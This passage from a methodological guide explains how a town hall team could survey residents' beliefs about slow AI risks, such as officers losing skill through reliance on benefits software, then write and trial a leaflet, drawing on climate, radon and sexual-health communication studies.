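The team should therefore add a false but reassuring statement, such as "If the council switched the software off after ten years, staff could take over all the claims the next morning." It contradicts statement B, so anyone who calls both true is probably agreeing out of habit.

### When the question teaches the answer

In the invented interviews, one person in 20 brought up the link in statement D. In a survey, half the town might agree with the statement because it spells out the link and sounds shrewd. The team would then report that the public understands how governments treat people they no longer need, even though most respondents had first come across the idea in the survey itself.

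An open question can guard against this if it comes first, on its own page, with no way to return to it. For the leverage chain, the question could be "If computers could do most people's jobs, what else would change?" The statements can then follow in random order, because one may suggest the answer to another. Dryden and colleagues reversed the order of two sets of questions in half their postal surveys and found no effect, but with 119 replies they would have detected only a large one.

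People who repeatedly see a false statement may also come to remember it as true. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest telling respondents the right answers before they leave. The team should do this, but it then cannot treat the same people's answers next year as representative of the town.

Experts should check each statement before anyone answers it. The questionnaire in *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* originally included an item on whether people could judge a pesticide's danger from knowing if it killed bugs, weeds or plant diseases. An entomologist objected that insecticides range from insecticidal soap to highly toxic chemicals, so the answer depends on the product, and the researchers dropped the item. "AI makes officers worse at their jobs" should also be dropped, because the answer depends on what the software does and how much the officers leave to it. The pesticide researchers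 also replaced "chemical structure" with "the family of chemicals" after science educators reviewed the wording.

Members of the audience also need to test the draft by reading each item aloud and saying what they think it means. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe how surveys about inflation avoid the technical word and ask about "prices in general." Some respondents then think of their own shopping, especially petrol, and their answers vary much more than answers about inflation do. A plain word doesn't help if people interpret it differently. For example, an officer might read "rusty" as slower when the team meant more likely to make mistakes.

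### How much 400 answers can show

Suppose that 400 randomly chosen residents answer and 30% of them believe statement B. A different 400 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual margin, which captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 such surveys, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of people. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 0.045, or 4.5 points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 25.5% and 34.5%.

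A year later, the team asks another 400 people and 38% believe the statement. Both surveys contain chance error, so the margin for the difference is larger than for either survey alone:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 400) = 0.065

The 8-point rise has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the real rise could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14.5 points. The team can say with some confidence that the misconception has spread, but not by how much. Even if the true rise is 8 points, two surveys of this size have only about a two in three chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 34%, the team would need about 2,100 people in each survey.

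Estimates for smaller groups are even less certain. If 80 of the 400 respondents have claimed benefits themselves, a 30% result among them is uncertain by 10 points either way. A team that compares 20 statements between two years should expect about one to show a significant change at the 5% level even if no beliefs have changed, so it helps to name the two or three most important statements in advance.

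The formula covers only random sampling error, not bias from who replies. Dryden and colleagues wrote to 400 randomly selected households, and the 119 people who replied had an average age of 56, compared with 41 for the county. If similar people reply each year, much of this bias cancels out when the surveys are compared. Switching from post to the internet between surveys would reintroduce it.

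### What happened with climate change

The Carnegie Mellon group's early work on climate change is especially useful here because members of the group repeated their survey 17 years later. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) reported the interviews in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* In a second paper with the same title, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) reported the survey, which asked about the causes and effects of global warming and the remedies for it.

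The interviewers had simply asked people to tell them about climate change. People confused global warming with the ozone hole, and climate with weather. In the 1992 survey, only 18% of respondents mentioned burning fossil fuels as a cause without prompting. Respondents also could not distinguish actions that would slow climate change from good environmental habits in general.

In 2009, the researchers gave the same questionnaire to a similarly well-educated group (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010, *Now what do people know about global climate change?*). People now rarely mentioned ozone depletion as a cause, were far more likely to mention energy use unprompted, and had begun to distinguish climate measures from general environmental ones. Many still did not fully appreciate that carbon dioxide is the main cause or that most of it comes from fossil fuels, and many named natural cycles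 as a cause.

*Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010) reports a national survey by Yale University in which large majorities agreed, when asked directly, that the ozone hole and spray cans cause global warming. Only 45% understood that carbon dioxide traps heat, and 57% knew what the greenhouse effect is. The Yale sample was less educated than the Pittsburgh groups, in which the ozone confusion seemed nearly gone, and this explains some of the contrast. The form of the question probably explains some too, since a person who no longer thinks of ozone unprompted may still accept it as a cause when a question offers it. An AI survey therefore needs both open questions, which show what people reason from, and closed ones, which show what they would believe if somebody told them.

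The two Pittsburgh surveys are limited evidence of change. Read and colleagues surveyed people who were easy to reach, so the margins above do not strictly apply, and some of the improvement may reflect who took part. Reynolds and colleagues point to a decade of explosive attention to climate change in politics and the media. That attention probably had an effect, but there is no comparable decade without it to measure the effect against.

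### Misjudging what builds up

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while ordinary air pollution such as smog clears in hours or days. Dryden and colleagues asked people to imagine that factories, transport and power plants stopped emitting one or the other today, and to say how long the air would take to return to its earlier state. In both their postal survey and an online survey of 1,013 Americans, more than 70% gave the same answer for both pollutants. The typical answer was decades, which is far too long for smog and far too short for carbon dioxide. About a quarter of respondents thought that if climate change became serious, people could stop it at that point.

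John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Linda Booth Sweeney had used drawings to study the same difficulty. In a study published in 2007, they showed MIT graduate students a curve of carbon dioxide in the air that rises and then levels off, and asked them to sketch the emissions that would produce it. The level can hold steady only once emissions fall to the rate at which oceans and plants remove the gas. Most students drew emissions that stayed above that rate, as if the two curves had to look alike.

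In 2009, Sterman, Matthew Cronin and Cleotilde Gonzalez reported that people also failed simpler problems, such as ones about shoppers entering and leaving a store, and that trouble reading graphs did not explain the failures. The survey by Dryden and colleagues supports this finding, since it used no graph. Dryden and colleagues hope that a tested analogy, such as a bath with a large tap and a small drain, can teach the point.

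It is less clear whether the mistake affects what people want done. Dryden and colleagues found no relation between beliefs about how long the gas stays in the atmosphere and support for acting now. But 81% of their postal respondents supported acting now, and the fullest analysis covered only 91 people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Skill also builds up through practice and declines through forgetting. People who make the carbon mistake may assume that skills stop declining once the council stops handing over more work. In the earlier calculation, an officer who kept doing a fifth of her claims herself still lost skill for years. A fifth statement could test this: "If the council gives the software no more claims than it does now, the officers' skills will stop getting worse." This is false if officers have only recently cut back on practice, so the statement has to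 include when the software arrived.

### What carries over to AI

The order of the steps carries over to studies of AI risk, as does the practice of asking open and closed questions together. The problem with remedies probably does too. Respondents in 1992 recommended anything environmentally friendly, and people worried about dependence on AI may recommend anything that sounds cautious, such as banning chatbots in schools, whether or not it helps officers maintain their skills.

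*Messaging on Slow Impacts* (Canfield, Mulvaney and Merrill, 2021) applies lessons from climate communication to fertiliser and sewage pollution in coastal waters, and finds that slow hazards also differ from one another. A bay can go from clean to polluted and back within one person's lifetime, while the worst effects of climate change stretch across generations. Lost skill seems more like the pollution of a bay, since new staff can learn to decide claims within years. Lost leverage might last much longer, but nobody knows.

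Canfield and colleagues also describe "shifting baselines," in which what people consider normal changes along with the system. An officer who joined after the software arrived has never seen the office without it. The questionnaire should record when each person started, so the team can compare newcomers with longer-serving staff. Otherwise the town may appear to grow less worried only because those who remember working without the software have retired.

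The largest difference is that the correct answers about AI can change between two surveys. Scientists had understood the role of greenhouse gases for over a century, so Reynolds and colleagues could reuse a 17-year-old questionnaire, and someone who ignored carbon dioxide was as wrong in 2009 as in 1992. For AI, suppose that 70% of residents say every year that a person reads each claim before the council decides it. This is correct in the first year, but then the council upgrades its software and stops the practice. The share of residents who are correct falls from 70% to 30%, though nobody has changed their mind.

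A dated answer key helps separate changes in people's beliefs from changes in the correct answers. For each survey, the team reports the share of respondents who called a statement true, their score by that year's key, and their score by today's key. A change in the share means that beliefs have changed, while a change only in the score means that the software or expert opinion has changed.

### How often to ask again

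A yearly survey suits most towns, but experts should review the answer key before each round, and at least every six months, to identify which statements have become true, false or disputed. The team should also hold 10 to 15 new open interviews each year, because residents may have acquired beliefs that last year's questionnaire does not mention.

Surveying more often would add little. If a belief spreads by 3 points a year, two surveys of 400 people need to be more than two years apart before the change exceeds the 6.5-point margin of error, so differences between monthly surveys would mostly be due to chance. The money would be better spent on a larger yearly sample, except when the council is about to make a decision and needs current figures.

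Each round of the survey should take place in the same calendar month. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin cite research in which Americans became more concerned about climate change when local temperatures rose, and people in Britain became more concerned when the weather turned wet. A software failure or redundancies could similarly raise concern about AI, so the team should also keep a list of local events.

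Surveying the same people again makes change easier to detect. If their two answers correlate at 0.5, the margin of error for a rise from 30% to 38% falls from 6.5 points to about 4.6. But these people have already seen the statements, and may have looked up the answers or been told them. A reasonable compromise is to survey half the original sample again and recruit new people for the other half. If the returning half does much better than the newcomers, they have probably learned from the questionnaire.

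Surveys also need to keep the same terms over time. Jon Krosnick of Stanford University has led national surveys on the climate since 1997. According to Resources for the Future, a research institute that publishes them, the surveys have always used and defined the term "global warming", even as "climate change" became more popular. "AI" is a worse term to keep, because its meaning could shift from chatbots to systems that act on their own without respondents noticing. A description such as "software that drafts decisions on claims" will probably keep its meaning longer.

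When a phrase goes out of date, the team can give half the sample the old wording and half the new for one year to measure how much of any change is due to the wording. With 200 people in each half, only a difference of at least about 9 points could be distinguished from chance, so that year's survey should be larger than usual.

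## Writing a communication and testing whether it works

After the survey, the town hall's team knows which links are missing from residents' beliefs and how many residents hold each misconception. A leaflet has room to address only a few of these gaps and misconceptions. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend a short text about the common misunderstandings that most affect what people do. Climate experts have often instead given people long lists of ways to save energy without indicating which ones matter. People then keep turning off the lights, which saves relatively little energy.

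### Ranking the gaps

A missing link is worth including in the leaflet if learning it would lead people to choose differently. For each one, the team can multiply the share of residents who lack it by the share of those residents who would change their choice after learning it. The survey provides the first number. To estimate the second, the team can run a small experiment in which people choose between the options, read one sentence about one link, and choose again. A comparison group reads a sentence about something else, since some people change their answer just from being asked twice.

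Suppose residents are about to vote on a rule that officers must decide at least 60% of claims without the software. In the table below, the shares of people who lack each link come from the 20 invented interviews, assuming the survey confirmed them. The other figures are also invented.

| Link | Residents who lack it | Of these, share who would switch | Votes changed per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
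| 4 → 5: people without the skill cannot check AI | 70% | 25% | 18 |
| 5 → 6: this makes it expensive to stop using AI | 80% | 15% | 12 |
| 9 → 10: institutions respond less to people with less bargaining power | 95% | 10% | 10 |
| 3 → 4: people who practise less lose the skill | 30% | 20% | 6 |
| 2 → 7: AI does work that people used to do | 15% | 5% | 1 |

The widest gap between expert and public beliefs comes only third, because few people would vote differently after learning about bargaining power. Experts also dispute that link, which makes it harder to explain in a short leaflet.

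The team should count everyone who switches, in either direction. Counting only people who moved towards the rule would favour the sentences that win votes for it. The table also presents the links as separate lessons, but learning link 4 → 5 won't help a resident who doubts that skill depends on practice (3 → 4), so the leaflet needs a short reminder of that link too.

Misconceptions can be ranked the same way, but correcting them takes careful wording. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin cite research in which brochures that set myths beside facts made readers more likely to remember the myths. The leaflet can say that going back to staff decisions would be slow and expensive but possible, without repeating the claim that the town "can never go back."

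### A draft passage and its faults

The wording should come from the interviews where possible. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend a US fifth- or sixth-grade reading level (about age 10 to 12) and report that simpler text can help people understand without making them think less of its quality. Here is a first attempt at link 4 → 5.

> The town council may buy a program that drafts decisions on benefit claims. An officer would still read and sign each draft. To spot a mistake, she has to know how she would have decided the claim herself. People tend to get worse at tasks they stop doing. So if the program drafts nearly every decision, she may slowly lose the skill she needs to catch its errors, while the letters look the same as before. The council could have officers decide some claims without the program, but this would take more staff time. Experts do not know how many claims an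 officer must decide to stay good at it.

The passage has 110 words, 9 sentences and 141 syllables. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which many word processors calculate, converts these into a school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The grade is 4.3, so a ten-year-old should be able to read the text. But the formula measures only length, so replacing "lose" with "keep" in the sentence about the officer's skill would change the meaning without changing the grade.

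An expert on benefits would probably object to the third sentence, because an officer can catch some mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth, by comparing the draft with the file, even if she could no longer decide the claim. The passage also leaves out why a council would want the software. If it pays people three weeks sooner, or makes fewer errors than officers do, residents should know that before they vote.

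Readers find other faults when they read the draft aloud and say what they think, as they did with the survey questions. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin give the example of heat warnings for "vulnerable older adults", which may fail because even people over 70 may object to being called old and may not feel vulnerable. In the draft above, some readers might take "program" to mean a welfare scheme. The sentence "The letters would look the same as before" is meant to explain why nobody would notice the problem, but a reader could find it reassuring. Someone who thinks AI makes people lazy might read the fifth sentence as a complaint about officers.

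A handful of readers is enough to find the common problems. If a third of the audience would misread a sentence, the chance that eight readers all get it right is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. The experts then check the new wording, because a simpler sentence may no longer be true, and new readers test the version the experts accept. This can take several rounds. After one round, the passage might look like this.

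> The town hall may buy software that writes decisions on benefit claims. It could get people their money sooner, and it may make fewer mistakes than officers do. An officer would still check each decision. To spot a wrong decision, she has to know how to make it herself. People get worse at tasks they stop doing, however hard they work. If the software writes nearly every decision, she may lose that skill over a few years without anyone noticing. The council could have officers decide some claims themselves, which would take more staff time. Experts do not know how many claims officers would need to decide to keep the skill.

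The draft's reading grade has risen to about 6, the top of the recommended range, mostly because of the added qualifications. The draft is ready for a trial once new readers can explain the link in their own words and the experts accept every sentence. The team will then know that people can understand the passage, but not whether it is better than the leaflet the council would otherwise have printed.

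### The radon brochures

The Carnegie Mellon group compared its radon brochures with others in two ways. In one, Atman and colleagues compared the texts. Their two brochures contained roughly the same expert facts as the EPA's, but did better on other aspects of content, structure and organisation, judged by standards the group had proposed as part of the same approach. The comparison therefore mainly showed that the brochures followed the group's own advice.

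*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, the companion paper by Bostrom and colleagues, reports a test of three radon brochures. The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to read a brochure, while a comparison group did an unrelated task. Some participants thought aloud as they read. The tests included seven multiple-choice questions, 58 statements to rate on a scale from true to false that allowed for doubt, recall in the reader's own words, and problems to solve. Readers of the researchers' own brochures scored better on knowledge and made more favourable comments.

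The result is encouraging, but the participants were undergraduates, most of whom have no house to test for radon. The researchers wrote both the brochures and the 58 statements used to test readers, and the statements covered misconceptions that the brochures were meant to correct. Problems are a fairer test because readers cannot solve them just by recognising a sentence. Nobody measured whether the brochures led anyone to test a home.

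### What the review of 12 studies found

The reviewers searched for similar tests in February 2014. They found over 100 papers that applied the method, but 90 of these did not produce a communication. Only 12 studies had produced and tested one. Their topics included mobile phone masts, contraception, and carbon monoxide in a Mexican town, for which the researchers drew a comic book.

The reviewers report that all 12 studies found a benefit on at least some measures, but for several this meant little. Only eight had a control group. Of the other four, one compared readers' scores with the 50% expected from guessing, one compared the same people before and after reading, and two compared different formats of their own text. The reviewers count a German trial of contraception brochures as a success, although readers of both brochures learned something and the review's table shows no difference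 from the control in knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

In most studies, the same researcher also wrote both the communication and the questions about it. If the questions cover facts that appear only in the researcher's text, the group that didn't read it is bound to do worse. Eleven of the studies measured knowledge, but only one measured behaviour. Since most controls differed from the new text in content as well as wording, a better score could have come from the choice of facts, how they were explained, or the pictures.

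Five studies reported random assignment. The reviewers considered two of them the strongest in design, the German trial and an American trial of a video about sexual health. In both, people who received the new material knew no more than the control group. Two studies are too few to conclude that the benefit for knowledge disappears in better trials, and both control groups also received good information. Still, these results are a reason to give the weaker studies less weight.

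The reviewers also asked whether a quicker way of writing might work nearly as well. They could not tell, because hardly any studies described how the control text was developed. They concluded that the approach deserved a full systematic review that included unpublished tests, since researchers are less likely to publish null results.

### A video about sexual health, tested twice

Only the American trial measured behaviour. In *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk*, Downs, Murray and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 300 urban girls to an interactive video, a book with the same content, or commercial brochures. The girls returned to the material after one, three and six months. Those who saw the video were more likely to report abstinence in the first three months and reported fewer condom failures in the next three. At six months they were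 less likely to report that a doctor had diagnosed a sexually transmitted disease. Knowledge did not differ significantly between the groups.

The interviews behind the video help explain how behaviour could change without extra knowledge. Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report in *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior* that beliefs about social norms strongly influenced girls' decisions. The girls needed ways they found acceptable to act on what they knew. The video pauses when a character faces a decision, and the viewer chooses what the character does next and practises her own response in her head.

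The trial's abstract reports a significant difference in infections only in the diagnoses that girls reported themselves. The laboratory test for chlamydia showed a trend in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. This evidence is weaker than the scoping review suggests when it states that clinical tests found twice as many infections in the control group.

The trial also provides less evidence about the mental models approach than about video. The book had the same content as the video, so the difference between those two groups came from the medium. Only the comparison with commercial brochures tested the content developed from the interviews, and the medium differed there too.

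The researchers later remade the video as *Seventeen Days*, with a new cast and more about pregnancy. *Evaluation of Seventeen Days in Ohio, Pennsylvania, and West Virginia* (Eichner, Salaway and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,317 sexually active girls at 20 clinics to this video or to one about safe driving. Six months later, 37% of the first group and 38% of the second reported abstaining or always using a condom. Pregnancies and infections did not differ significantly either.

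The trial had serious problems. Only 674 girls completed the six-month survey. Of these, 150 said they had had sex but left the question about protection blank, and the researchers assumed they had not used a condom. Programming errors destroyed other answers. In the video group, 39% did not finish the 35 minutes of core material, but the figure was only 18% among the girls in the final analysis, so poor viewing can explain only part of the result. With samples of this size, the data are still compatible with a benefit of about six points.

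The video did have one small effect. *Video Intervention to Increase Perceived Self-Efficacy for Condom Use* (Downs, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2018) reported that the video made girls more confident about getting condoms. But at the start of the trial, girls with more of this confidence were no more likely to use condoms. Confidence about negotiating with a partner did predict use, but the paper's summary reports no gain in that. A team working on AI could make the same mistake if it measured whether officers feel able to check drafts but not how many errors they catch.

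### Explaining why chatbots go wrong

A recent experiment tested an idea central to the method, that people need to know how a risk arises. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied the use of language models for health questions by randomly assigning 500 American adults to one of five groups. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing particular risks, each with an example conversation and an explanation of why the reply was inappropriate. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, and two of these groups first read cards about how the models work, for instance that they generate text by probability.

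On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the risk cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model (3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that chance could explain). Explaining the mechanism did not significantly change either measure, though it may have lowered trust slightly.

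This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes explanations will help, but the study did not test the mental models approach. Zhou and colleagues took the risks and mechanisms from lists written by researchers for other researchers, and deliberately kept the original wording. They did not interview people beforehand to find out which causal links they were missing. Some readers already knew the mechanisms, and others misread the examples. One reader saw that a chatbot had mentioned a user's age and inferred that the chatbot was secretly collecting data. Reading a few cards aloud with members of the audience would probably have exposed such misreadings.

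Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who did worst on two quiz questions about AI trusted the models most and felt most confident about when to use them. For them, lower confidence would have been an improvement. The cards raised confidence only among people who did well on the quiz. Nobody checked whether participants went on to make better decisions.

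The written comments are more useful for drafting a leaflet. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. A leaflet about dependence that told residents to "stay in control" of the software could likewise leave them without a specific action to take. The sample passage avoids this by naming something the council could do.

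### A trial for slow AI risks

The town hall's team could randomly assign residents to four groups. One would receive the leaflet it has developed. Another would receive the same facts as a plain list, without the sentences that connect them, to test whether explaining the links matters. A third would receive a leaflet of the same length written by council staff who had not seen the interviews, to test whether the months of research improved the leaflet. The last would receive a leaflet on recycling. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin suggest giving unrelated material because people who receive nothing tend to lose interest and drop out. Comparing the other groups with this one would also account for news about AI that everyone hears during the study.

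To avoid the fault in the older tests, someone outside the team should write the questions before seeing any of the leaflets. They should ask people to reason about a case that none of the leaflets mentions. For example:

*A hospital pharmacy lets software check every prescription for dangerous combinations of drugs. Six years later, the supplier raises its price to five times as much. What do you think the hospital will do, and why?*

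Someone who understands the dependence chain might answer that the hospital will have to pay while it retrains its pharmacists, because they are out of practice. Someone who has learned only that AI is dangerous could also answer that the hospital will have to pay, but without giving the reason. The questionnaire therefore needs a harmless case too, such as a library that uses software to send reminders about overdue books. If the supplier raised its price, the library could send the reminders itself the next week. People who predict that the library is also trapped have become more pessimistic without becoming better informed. Two coders who do not know which leaflet each person read can mark which links in the chain the answers contain.

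The team should ask the main questions right after reading and again six months later, with new cases. In the first trial of the sexual health video, the difference in abstinence appeared in the first three months but not in the next three. Dependence takes years to develop, so the leaflet will help people when they vote only if they still remember it months after reading it.

Suppose 30% of people in the recycling group explain the pharmacy case correctly, and the team hopes for 45% in the group with its own leaflet. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the team needs about 160 people per group at the end of the trial. The repeat trial lost nearly half its participants by six months, so the team should start with about 320 per group, or 1,280 in all. Detecting a difference between two good leaflets would take far more people, about 1,500 per group if one produced 40% and the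 other 45%. A town probably cannot afford a trial that large, but several towns that buy the same software could run it together.

The analysis should include people who never opened the leaflet, since many residents will throw the real one away. The team should also name its main outcome and test the online questionnaire before the trial starts. Eichner and colleagues had no time to test theirs thoroughly, which weakened their data on the behaviour the trial was about.

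### Where informing ends and persuading begins

Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin think persuasion may be defensible only when the recommended action would benefit everyone, such as leaving a flood zone under an evacuation order. Whether to buy flood insurance depends on a household's preferences, so experts should give people the facts and let them decide. Few choices about slow AI change resemble an evacuation. For example, the rule that officers decide 60% of claims would cost money that residents might prefer to spend on a school, and an officer who retires next year has little reason to keep practising for her own sake.

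When experts dispute a link, presenting it as fact takes a side. A leaflet for voters could leave out link 9 → 10 if the vote doesn't depend on it. Otherwise it can give each view with its main reason: "Some researchers think governments will listen less to people whose work and taxes they no longer need, as in some countries that rely on oil income. Others expect elections and courts to protect people, as in Norway." Someone from each side should confirm that the leaflet describes their view fairly. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin call for including experts with opposing views when gathering the science on a contested topic, and the same people can check the text. Without them, a leaflet may present disagreement as ignorance, which is the main point of the deficit objection.

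A leaflet can also push people by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. The first draft of the sample passage did this by omitting the benefits of the software. Leaving out a word can have the same effect. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin suggest that advice on preparing for floods and storms may work better without the term "climate change", and some conservative American towns have invested in their infrastructure without using it. A council could write about "claims software" and never mention AI. That seems fair if only the software's behaviour matters to the vote. But if residents would feel misled when they found out later, the council should use the word "AI".

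A text can also change beliefs it never discusses. For example, the FrameWorks definition of AI seemed to ease people's fear of losing control of AI. The trial should therefore include a few questions on related subjects, such as whether people can turn off an AI that misbehaves. If those answers change for no good reason, the team should revise the leaflet.

The choice of outcome also matters. Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that good risk messages would lower trust, which was reasonable because the people who understood the models least trusted them most. But a message can lower trust in a chatbot's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. If the town's team measured success by support for the 60% rule, a frightening leaflet would score best. The team could instead ask residents at the start what matters most to them, such as quick payments, low taxes or being able to overrule the software,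 and later check whether their votes fit those priorities better. An informative leaflet might lead some residents to support the rule and others to oppose it.

Before the trial, the team can commit in writing to distributing the leaflet if it improves people's reasoning, even if it reduces support for the team's preferred policy. A union or an AI company might reasonably refuse to promise that. It can still publish a leaflet, but the front should show who paid for it and what they want.
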